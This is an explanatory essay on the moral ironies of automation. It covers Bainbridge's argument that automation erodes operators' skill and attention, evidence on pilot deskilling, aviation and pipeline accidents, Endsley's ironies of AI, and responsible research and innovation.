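# The moral ironies of automation and responsible research and innovation

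## What are the moral ironies of automation?

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person previously carried out. In an automated chemical plant, for example, a computer holds temperatures, pressures and flows at their set values more steadily than a person could, while a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The moral ironies of automation are outcomes like those of this seemingly safe arrangement. An operator who no longer runs the process by hand gets worse at running it and knows less about its state at any given moment, but still has to answer for it when it fails.

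Suppose that deposits slowly clog the heat exchanger that cools a reactor. The computer compensates by opening the cooling valve a little wider each day, so the temperature stays on target and the operator's main display shows nothing unusual. Some weeks later the valve is fully open and the computer can add no more cooling. The temperature climbs, an alarm sounds, and the operator has a few minutes to work out what is happening and bring the reactor back under control. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control.

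Some people who run such plants describe the operator's job in much the same way. Vegter, Blok and Wesselink (2025), in *Process industry disrupted*, studied how a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant were adopting data-analysis tools. An engineer at the chemical plant told them that "in principle the operator shouldn't do anything", except when something stops or looks abnormal. A manager there spoke of smaller shifts and of workers' fear of being solely responsible for the factory with only three people on site. These few interviews cannot show how common such views are. Still, the engineer's exception matters because abnormal cases demand the most of an operator.

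### Irony and moral irony

Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Designers automate a plant partly to remove an unreliable human from it, yet the more advanced the control system becomes, the more may depend on the human who remains. The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, credit Bainbridge with a narrower idea, a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. The difference matters a little because Bainbridge's wording makes an irony depend on what somebody expected, and after forty years of warnings an engineer can hardly be surprised by the result. The narrower definition doesn't depend on expectations, since a safety measure can create a new danger whether or not anyone foresaw it.

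Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds Bainbridge's points still pertinent to AI and adds five new ironies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the original irony for AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction: the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

The phrase "moral irony" has no settled definition. Bainbridge wrote mostly about performance, but also made a moral complaint, that the monitoring job is "very boring but very responsible" and gives no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility calls for. This complaint suggests a working definition: a moral irony of automation is automation that people introduce for a good end but that undermines the human abilities or fair responsibility on which that end depends.

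The last clause of the definition excludes harmless losses of skill. Few people can now extract a square root by hand, but nobody's safety depends on it. A reactor operator's lost skill does matter if the plant's safety plan assumes the operator still has it. The definition also excludes a company that automates purely to cut wages, which may be unjust but doesn't defeat any good purpose the company had. Motives are usually mixed in real cases. As Vegter and colleagues describe, European policymakers promote AI in these industries to make manufacturing more sustainable, while the manager at the chemical plant also noted that the site needed fewer new staff.

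Moral ironies take three forms:

- Safety automation can weaken the people who back it up, as when years of reliable temperature control leave the plant operator unable to steady the reactor by hand.
- People can remain answerable for what they can no longer control, as when a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to catch the error.
- Moral judgement can weaken when machines take over the decisions that exercised it, as when a manager who has let software choose whom to dismiss for years no longer notices what makes a dismissal unfair.

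People back up automated systems in routine work as well as in emergencies. Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating people as unreliable parts, and argue that human adaptability keeps most systems working from day to day. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to relabel channels, zero instruments and rearrange a new patient monitor before each heart-bypass procedure to make it usable. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. A designer who saw only the finished display would not know how much skill went into it, or what would happen if the staff lost that skill.

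The nurse example comes from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The person blamed may still be partly at fault. *What's my role?* (2024) analyses the fatal crash of an Uber test car whose safety driver intervened too late and faced criminal liability for endangerment. The driver failed to watch the road, but Uber had underestimated how readily people stop watching a system that usually works, and had not monitored the driver's attention. Any unfairness lies in how the blame was divided.

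There is much less evidence that automation weakens moral judgement. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature on moral deskilling is conceptual or narrative. For now, moral deskilling is a hypothesis that is plausible by analogy with other skills.

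### The operator's job in seven terms

The company keeps an operator in the control room for human oversight, the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, stop or override an automated system. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives two purposes for this oversight in safety-critical work: to reduce risk, and to keep responsible human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. These purposes can conflict. An interlock that stops the operator from closing the cooling valve will prevent some accidents, but it also removes some of the control that made the operator responsible. In extreme cases, according to the same paper, the overseer becomes a scapegoat.

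Oversight requires vigilance, or sustained attention to something that rarely changes, in this case a temperature reading that has not moved for weeks. Drawing on experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention of this kind for only about half an hour, while a shift lasts eight hours. At the pharmaceutical plant that Vegter and colleagues studied, a senior operator said that nobody could keep watching the new tool's screen for a whole shift, and that colleagues had given up logging in.

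Situation awareness is perceiving and understanding the current state of a system well enough to foresee what it will do next. The reactor operator has it if they have seen that the cooling valve is nearly fully open, understand that the exchanger is clogging, and expect the temperature to rise. This awareness takes time to build, which an operator responding to an alarm does not have. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

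People who have been watching a process instead of controlling it intervene more slowly and less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When an alarm sounds, a reactor operator who has been monitoring must first work out what someone operating the valve by hand would already know. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission presentation, makes the same point about AI, saying that people overseeing it are less aware of what is happening and take over less effectively.

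Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. After a faultless year, the operator stops calling up the valve position. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. For behavior to count as complacency, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires that a person monitor an automated system less often than some norm and that a performance failure follow. Whether an operator was complacent therefore depends on where the norm is set. Frequent checks on a nearly perfect system take attention that other equipment may need, and after an accident people are tempted to set a higher norm than anyone would have chosen the day before.

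Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about software that advises on hiring, uses the standard names for these, errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator who believes diagnostic software that wrongly attributes a rising temperature to a faulty sensor makes an error of commission. An operator who never checks a valve as it creeps open over several weeks, because no alarm has sounded, makes an error of omission.

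Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. In Bainbridge's description, an experienced plant operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Somebody who has only monitored for years may have become inexperienced again. The word has an older and more political history. *Tools of war and virtue* traces it to Harry Braverman, who used it to describe what happened to a class of workers as managers and engineers took over the knowledge that craftsmen had held. Something similar happened in the chemical plant, where an engineer told Vegter and colleagues that the operators' tinkering was valuable because it showed the engineers what to automate next.

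*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) extends the term to cases in which reliance on technology prevents a skill from developing at all. These cases are better kept separate, because refresher training can restore a lost skill but not one that a person never had. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, for example, the pilots in the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had had no opportunity to learn how to respond to the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, because nobody had told them about it.

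### Three failures that look alike

After the reactor overheats, an investigator may find only that the operator responded late and badly, which at least three different failures could explain.

| Failure | In the control room | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the current situation | The operator did not know that the valve was fully open | A display of the valve's position, or time to catch up |
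| Deferring to the aid | The operator saw the temperature rise but accepted the software's verdict of a faulty sensor | An independent reading, and a reason to doubt the software |
| Having lost the skill | The operator understood the fault but made the temperature swing wildly when correcting it by hand | Regular practice |

Writers often conflate these problems. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* defines automation complacency broadly enough to include over-reliance, lost awareness and weakened skill. Slides from 2021 on the website of the US National Academies classify both complacency and automation bias under lost situation awareness, on the ground that people who rely on automation stop looking at the underlying process. That is often what happens, but an operator can also see the correct temperature and trust the software's incorrect output instead,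 and a better display would not prevent that error.

*A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* separates automation bias from deskilling. For both, it concludes that a rule assigning a person to override a machine will not work if working beside the machine has diminished that person's ability to override it.

The failures can also cause one another. Bainbridge observed that an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment, so losing skill also reduces awareness. A person who doubts their own skill also has a fairly good reason to defer. Researchers still have to measure the failures separately. An experiment in which people follow wrong advice measures deference, but it doesn't show whether their skill has declined. To find that out, researchers have to test people's unaided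 skill, preferably both before and after a long period of using the aid.

### Why the design stage matters

Responsible research and innovation (RRI), also called responsible innovation, is a framework in which innovators are expected to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own assumptions, include other people and change course in response. It became prominent in European research policy around 2010, and *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* applies it to computing.

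The reactor's designers settle much of the operator's position long before any alarm sounds. They decide whether the display shows the valve's position and whether the operator ever works the valve by hand. The consequences may take years to appear. Bainbridge remarked in 1983 that former manual operators were then monitoring the automated plants, and that the plants relied on skills later generations could not be expected to have. A badly designed plant can therefore run well for as long as its first operators stay. Scholars of technology call the general difficulty the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, developers can still change a technology but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change.

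Vegter and colleagues watched one of these early decisions in 2020. A researcher who was building a data-analysis tool for the chemical plant called an online meeting about it and asked for operators to attend. A plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist came, but no operators did. The technical staff explained that operators had little access to video calls. The meeting agreed that the tool was not yet ready for operators and left it with the technologist.

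## Why does automation make the remaining human work harder?

Bainbridge argues that designers' attempts to remove an unreliable operator tend to go wrong in two ways. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Bainbridge gave no figures because the people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. Second, designers can't automate a task unless they know how, so the operator has to do the rest. Nobody chose these remaining tasks because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

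Investigators attributed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly to operator errors. After the accident, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems. The accident investigator Barry Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counts Bainbridge's paper among those that explained why removing them would make matters worse.

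The operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, if it fails. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong with the process, so the operator has to do unusual things under pressure. At that moment they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to have the opposite effect on both. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies only to systems that depend on a person to take over when they fail.

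### Taking over by hand

Manual control depends on gain and timing. Gain is how far the operator moves a control in response to a given error, and timing is when they move it and how long they wait before moving it again. According to Bainbridge, gain and timing are especially likely to deteriorate when a person stops using a physical skill.

An experienced operator knows in advance how far to turn a valve and how long to wait for the effect. Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees too hot and the operator turns the cooling valve *k* times as far as necessary at each correction. Once the cooling has taken effect, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 1, the temperature lands on target. If *k* is 1.5, the reactor ends up 5 degrees too cold, then 2.5 degrees too hot after the next correction, and the swings die away. If *k* is 2.5, it ends up 15 degrees too cold, then 22.5 degrees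 too hot, and every further correction makes the error larger. Impatience has the same effect, because an operator who makes the right move, sees no change for a minute and repeats it twice has in effect chosen a *k* of 3.

Strauch finds this kind of oscillation in an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and the staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. When alarms showed that it had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit to silence them, handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns grew, and the mate switched to manual steering but made the swings larger still, until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch considers this an almost exact match for Bainbridge's prediction. The accident fits the predicted oscillation well, but it is weaker evidence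 that disuse had eroded the mate's skill, because the mate did not know about the changed settings and investigators criticised the crew's training on the navigation system.

Somebody who takes over from the automation also has to work out what is wrong, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She also argued that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Operators who have run a plant by hand can draw on what they learned to invent a strategy for an unfamiliar fault. Trainees who have only heard the same facts in a classroom probably won't understand or remember much of them. Calling the supervisor may not help either, because supervisors lose their knowledge too if they don't practise.

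Finally, the operator needs situation awareness. The manual operators who came in early for their shifts wanted more than a set of readings. In Bainbridge's account, they kept in mind the results of predictions and decisions they had already made, including what they planned to do next. The reactor's operator might think, for example, that the valve has opened much further this week, so the exchanger needs cleaning before the weekend. A display can immediately show the valve's position, but not the operator's plan.

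### Watching a quiet display

Monitoring is harder than it looks. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

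Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session, but a half-hour break restored it completely. Telling people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone made no difference. A telephone message urging them to try harder produced a sharp improvement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the call as a helpful interruption and conclude that urging people to pay attention doesn't work. But the call both interrupted people and urged them on, so it can't show which helped.

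Bainbridge concluded from this research that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", which is too strong. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy in Mackworth's test fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually after that. That loss would matter to a navy, but people were still detecting signals at the end. Performance does not always decline, either. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) cite a study of people inspecting mammograms whose ability to detect signs of cancer held steady. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's objection that the artificial watch imposed by experimenters produces the decline, and reply that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance.

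Researchers also disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, a watcher receives a noisy impression of each event and reports a signal when the impression's strength exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of signals and non-signals, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. A watcher can miss more signals because *d′* has shrunk or because the threshold has risen. If only the threshold has risen, false alarms fall along with correct detections. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a substantial average loss of sensitivity, with an effect size of 0.71. However, many of these experiments produced too few false alarms for a reliable estimate, and a watcher who looks away or daydreams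 can produce similar results.

The answer would matter in a control room, because an operator who sees the valve creeping open but hesitates to report it may need a manager who tolerates false alarms, while one who no longer notices needs a break or a better display. It is also unclear how far the laboratory results apply to real plants. Mackworth's signals came 36 times an hour, and a fault in a good plant may come once in several months. Rarer signals are harder to detect, which puts the operator in a worse position than Mackworth's volunteers. But performance declines more slowly when the events to inspect come slowly, as they do on most plant displays.

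Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and an operator who has seen it work for years won't check it very effectively. Managers can require a written log to force attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Even an attentive operator may see no sign of a fault if the controller has been correcting for it, as with the clogged heat exchanger.

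Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The computer can weigh more factors, more precisely and faster, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", asking how human judgement that was not good enough to make the decisions could tell which ones to accept.

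Operators can sometimes monitor a computer's decisions even when they couldn't make those decisions themselves. A person who could never calculate the best valve setting can still see that a tank is about to overflow, and recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. When a company automates to save money, the operator may also be able to make better decisions than the machine. The argument that monitoring is impossible is strongest where the computer's good decisions look strange to people, because the operator can't tell them from its mistakes.

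### A takeover at 41,000 feet

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco, when one of its four engines lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course by steering more and more to the left. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, and Strauch both use this case, and together they describe most of the mechanisms above.

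The pilots had been monitoring the autopilot for hours. As long as it could compensate, it kept the aircraft from drifting off course, which would have been the most obvious sign of trouble. When it reached the limit of what it could correct, it sounded an alert and disengaged, so the pilots got control when the aircraft was hardest to hold. Had they been flying by hand, they would have felt the growing effort needed to fly straight. Instead, they had to work out what had happened while the aircraft rolled and dived. During the 31,500-foot fall, the forces on the aircraft pulled the landing gear out of its housing, which slowed the descent and gave the pilots a chance to understand their situation. They regained control and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco.

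Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments properly. They suggested that he would probably have prevented the accident by promptly disengaging the autopilot and flying by hand, as all pilots learn to do when an engine fails. They may be right, but they also blamed him for failing at monitoring, which people do badly after several hours. The accident offers little evidence about lost skill, since neither account shows that the pilots had forgotten how to fly by hand, and they recovered the aircraft once they knew what it was doing.

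### Why the most reliable systems may need the most training

Operators get some practice at controlling the process and thinking about it each time they respond to an alarm. An operator who has to correct the plant manually every week gets about fifty chances to practise a year, while one who has to do so every ten years may get three or four in a career, each likely to be an emergency. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

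The most reliable plants can be the ones where training is hardest to justify financially, unless a failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a failure costs $100 million and good training would halve the loss. If failures happen once every ten years, the training is worth up to $5 million a year. If they happen once every hundred years, it is worth up to $500,000 a year, even though the operators need more of it. Strauch adds that training brings in no revenue, so companies have little financial reason to provide more than regulators require.

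Some operators find their own ways to practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought this showed how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they can take over if they have to.

### Bainbridge's remedies

The right remedy depends on how quickly the process can fail and whether anyone can stop it. Bainbridge wrote that a plant should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. If the process can wait several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can "buy time" with actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking. If the process can fail within seconds, as some nuclear reactors can, only an automatic response is fast enough.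 If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Alarms save people from having to watch a display on which little happens. Bainbridge was willing to have "alarms on alarms", but she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. People can also misread correct alarms. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch recounts that the operators thought they had a column separation, a gap in the flow that can form where a pipeline crosses hills. Operators correct that by raising the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. Their supervisors agreed with the diagnosis. The error lasted more than 17 hours, until an employee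 at the site told them the pipeline had burst. Over 800,000 gallons spilled.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. People can get worse gradually instead of failing all at once, which engineers call graceful degradation, but gradual decline in a machine is hard to notice. She proposed that automatic controllers should monitor what they control for unusual movements. This would detect the creeping cooling valve if the designer had anticipated that fault.

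If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and pace that the person can follow, even if another method is more efficient. This gives up some of the computer's benefit, and the checking itself takes effort. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

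To preserve manual skill, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, though she expected some readers to find the idea laughable. Some companies have done the reverse. According to Strauch, the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

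Where hands-on control is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process basically behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". The Michigan pipeline controllers had trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture.

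This does not mean that automation has made these industries more dangerous overall. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one in San Francisco four years earlier. He thinks more reliable equipment, better procedures and better training probably all helped. Bainbridge's argument explains the remaining accidents better than it predicts their number.

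### Too much automation or too little feedback?

Norman accepted most of this description but disagreed about the cause. He asked readers to compare a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. In both cases, the captain is no longer flying. But if an engine slowly loses power, the first officer will probably mention that the aircraft needs more and more correction, while the autopilot will correct for it without reporting it. Norman concluded that people wrongly blame "overautomation" for problems caused by a lack of continual feedback.

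His best evidence is a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987. The second officer told the captain that one tank was emptying although the engines were drawing from another, but he didn't know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. With the autopilot off, the aircraft began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly compensating.

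Norman also described a 1979 commuter aircraft crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer did not notice because the captain rarely answered anyway. When captains feigned incapacitation in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases show that a silent human colleague can also leave someone out of the loop. Automation can still be to blame, since an autopilot is silent by design and flies for much longer.

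Better feedback would have helped the China Airlines pilots and the operator of the clogged reactor, but it would not have taught anyone how far to turn a valve. Good feedback is also hard to provide. In the fuel-leak case, the crew missed the control wheel's position even though the autopilot was physically turning the wheel in front of them. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay, the second officer also missed it, despite having read the accident report. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to design a machine that keeps people informed without annoying them.

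Norman's paper recommends making automation either less intelligent or more so, because automation in between can take control but cannot handle every abnormality or explain itself. In a later essay about cars, he recalled arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because human supervisors become complacent. That argument is closer to Bainbridge's, since a complacent driver can ignore even good feedback.

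### Five ironies of AI

Norman wanted automation that comments on its work as a colleague would. AI models can now do something like this, but Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that it will solve the problem. Her five ironies are:

1. AI is still not very intelligent, and struggles with situations unlike those in its training data.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it, because its rules are hidden and may change as it learns.
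3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings, because they don't notice that their own awareness has slipped.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to detect, and people who start from its recommendation tend to look for evidence that agrees with it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

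The first irony is dated because it relied on the ChatGPT of early 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. Endsley inferred from it that AI would not take over whole functions and would have to work with people. That reason for keeping a person involved is weaker where AI can now do an entire task well. The other four ironies become more serious as AI improves, provided somebody still has to catch the remaining errors. Endsley had earlier called this general pattern an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

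The third irony has the most direct evidence. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very weak correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own estimates of it. People who don't know they have lost awareness of a situation have no reason to check it more closely. The second and fourth ironies rest more on reasoning about how machine learning works, so it is an open question how quickly people's understanding of a system falls as its capability rises.

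The fifth irony is a problem for Norman's talking autopilot. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information, and a fluent answer can leave all of that out. A system that explains every correction in plain English might keep a crew informed or give them confident but false reassurance. Endsley recommends that AI systems show what they perceive, what they expect to happen and how confident they are, and that developers test people and AI together before using the AI in safety-critical work. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said the ironies matter much less in low-risk uses, such as recommending a film.

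### Is human variability the problem?

Bainbridge and Endsley ask how to keep people fit to back up a machine. Hollnagel and Dekker, who reject the view of people as parts of a system, start from the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. This gap never closes, so training and procedures that suppress human variability can remove what was keeping the system safe.

They also identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the substitution principle, which holds that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. This is generally true only if the parts of the system don't interact. Her argument can be read as a counterexample, because a computer that takes over the cooling valve also changes what the operator knows, practises and pays attention to.

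But variability does not always help. The second officer who mentioned a puzzling fuel reading was adapting to an unexpected situation, and so were the ship's officers who raised the turning limit to stop the alarms. Hollnagel and Dekker recognise that variability has to stay within acceptable limits, and want managers to keep it there by learning how people really work instead of demanding compliance. They suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way, and what is the stupidest thing it asks them to do. Such questions could reveal that a crew routinely silences an alarm, but would be less useful for a fault the crew has never seen.

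## Have pilots, plant operators and drivers lost skill and attention?

Lowy reported in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (2011) that airline and safety officials feared Bainbridge's warning was coming true in the cockpit, nearly thirty years after she made it. They expected more deadly accidents involving pilots who had lost their hands-on instincts.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) note that the evidence for deskilling under automation is so far correlational. Most of it comes from simulators, where researchers switch the automation off and see how well pilots cope. A before-and-after test of pilots' unaided skill would need a comparison group who had kept flying by hand, but airlines could not realistically ask some pilots to give up the autopilot for years.

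### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew in a NASA simulator while the researchers took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real co-pilot, did not point out problems.

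The pilots still controlled the aircraft well. They flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. They strayed off course on only 1 of 48 occasions, although only two said they practised this kind of flying at least sometimes. They did worse in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

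Navigation was a bigger problem. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg of the route automatically, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

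Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have warned them. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot said that something was wrong. Only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

This pattern resembles what researchers found in 1971, when they trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills but got much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. The 747 pilots, however, had never stopped flying, and they were supposed to follow the computer's work, which might have kept their navigation skills fresh.

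To find out whether the pilots were following the flight, the researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following along lose the skill. That is plausible, but the researchers measured wandering and errors in the same session, so some pilots may just have been less attentive that day. The study also can't show how much any of the 16 pilots had declined, because it had no earlier test of them.

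Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots a harder test of hand flying immediately after their annual licence check. Each had to fly an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no flight director, then abandon the landing. Although none had failed the check, an examiner rated 22 percent as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted. Seventy-seven percent said that automation had made their own manual skills worse.

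Total flying hours did not predict how well these pilots flew. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than manual experience over a career. This comparison is less reliable than it appears, because the thesis tested more than 70 measures of flying and its p-values imply that it used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. By a two-sided test, recent practice is related to five measures and career-long manual flying to six. The relationship between recent practice and steady speed remains significant under the two-sided test. This matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents.

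*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, provides better evidence that recent practice matters. They tested 126 airline pilots, chosen at random so that confident volunteers would not skew the results. The pilots were split equally into short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers, and all flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, experience on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school.

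De Winter and colleagues caution that the long-haul and short-haul pilots flew aircraft of different weights, which could explain some of the gap. Because both groups had autopilots, the study is stronger evidence that landing less often weakens pilots' skills than that automation does, though automation removes practice in much the same way.

Other studies also suggest skill loss but are harder to interpret. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, studied 110 pilots and found that those more likely to use automated modes had weaker manual skills, but weaker pilots might choose more automation. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and they performed below the standard for a US airline licence. This is worrying whatever the cause, but it doesn't show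 that they once flew better.

Airline pilots probably lose some skill when they stop using it. The thinking that goes with manual flying seems more vulnerable than the hand movements, though Bainbridge worried more about the hand movements. Pilots whose airline only asks them to steer by hand occasionally, while the computer still navigates, may therefore be practising the wrong skill.

### Air France 447

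On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

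According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full power but kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled. The blocked probes began working again within about a minute, but nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

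The aircraft gave the pilots confusing feedback. When the measured speed was extremely low, the computers treated their measurements as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating that he should pull up. No display showed the angle at which the wings met the air. His colleague could not feel how he was moving his control stick, because the two pilots' sticks on an Airbus don't move together.

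Their training had also prepared them poorly for this failure. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Airliners handle differently in the thin air at that height, where pilots almost always use the autopilot.

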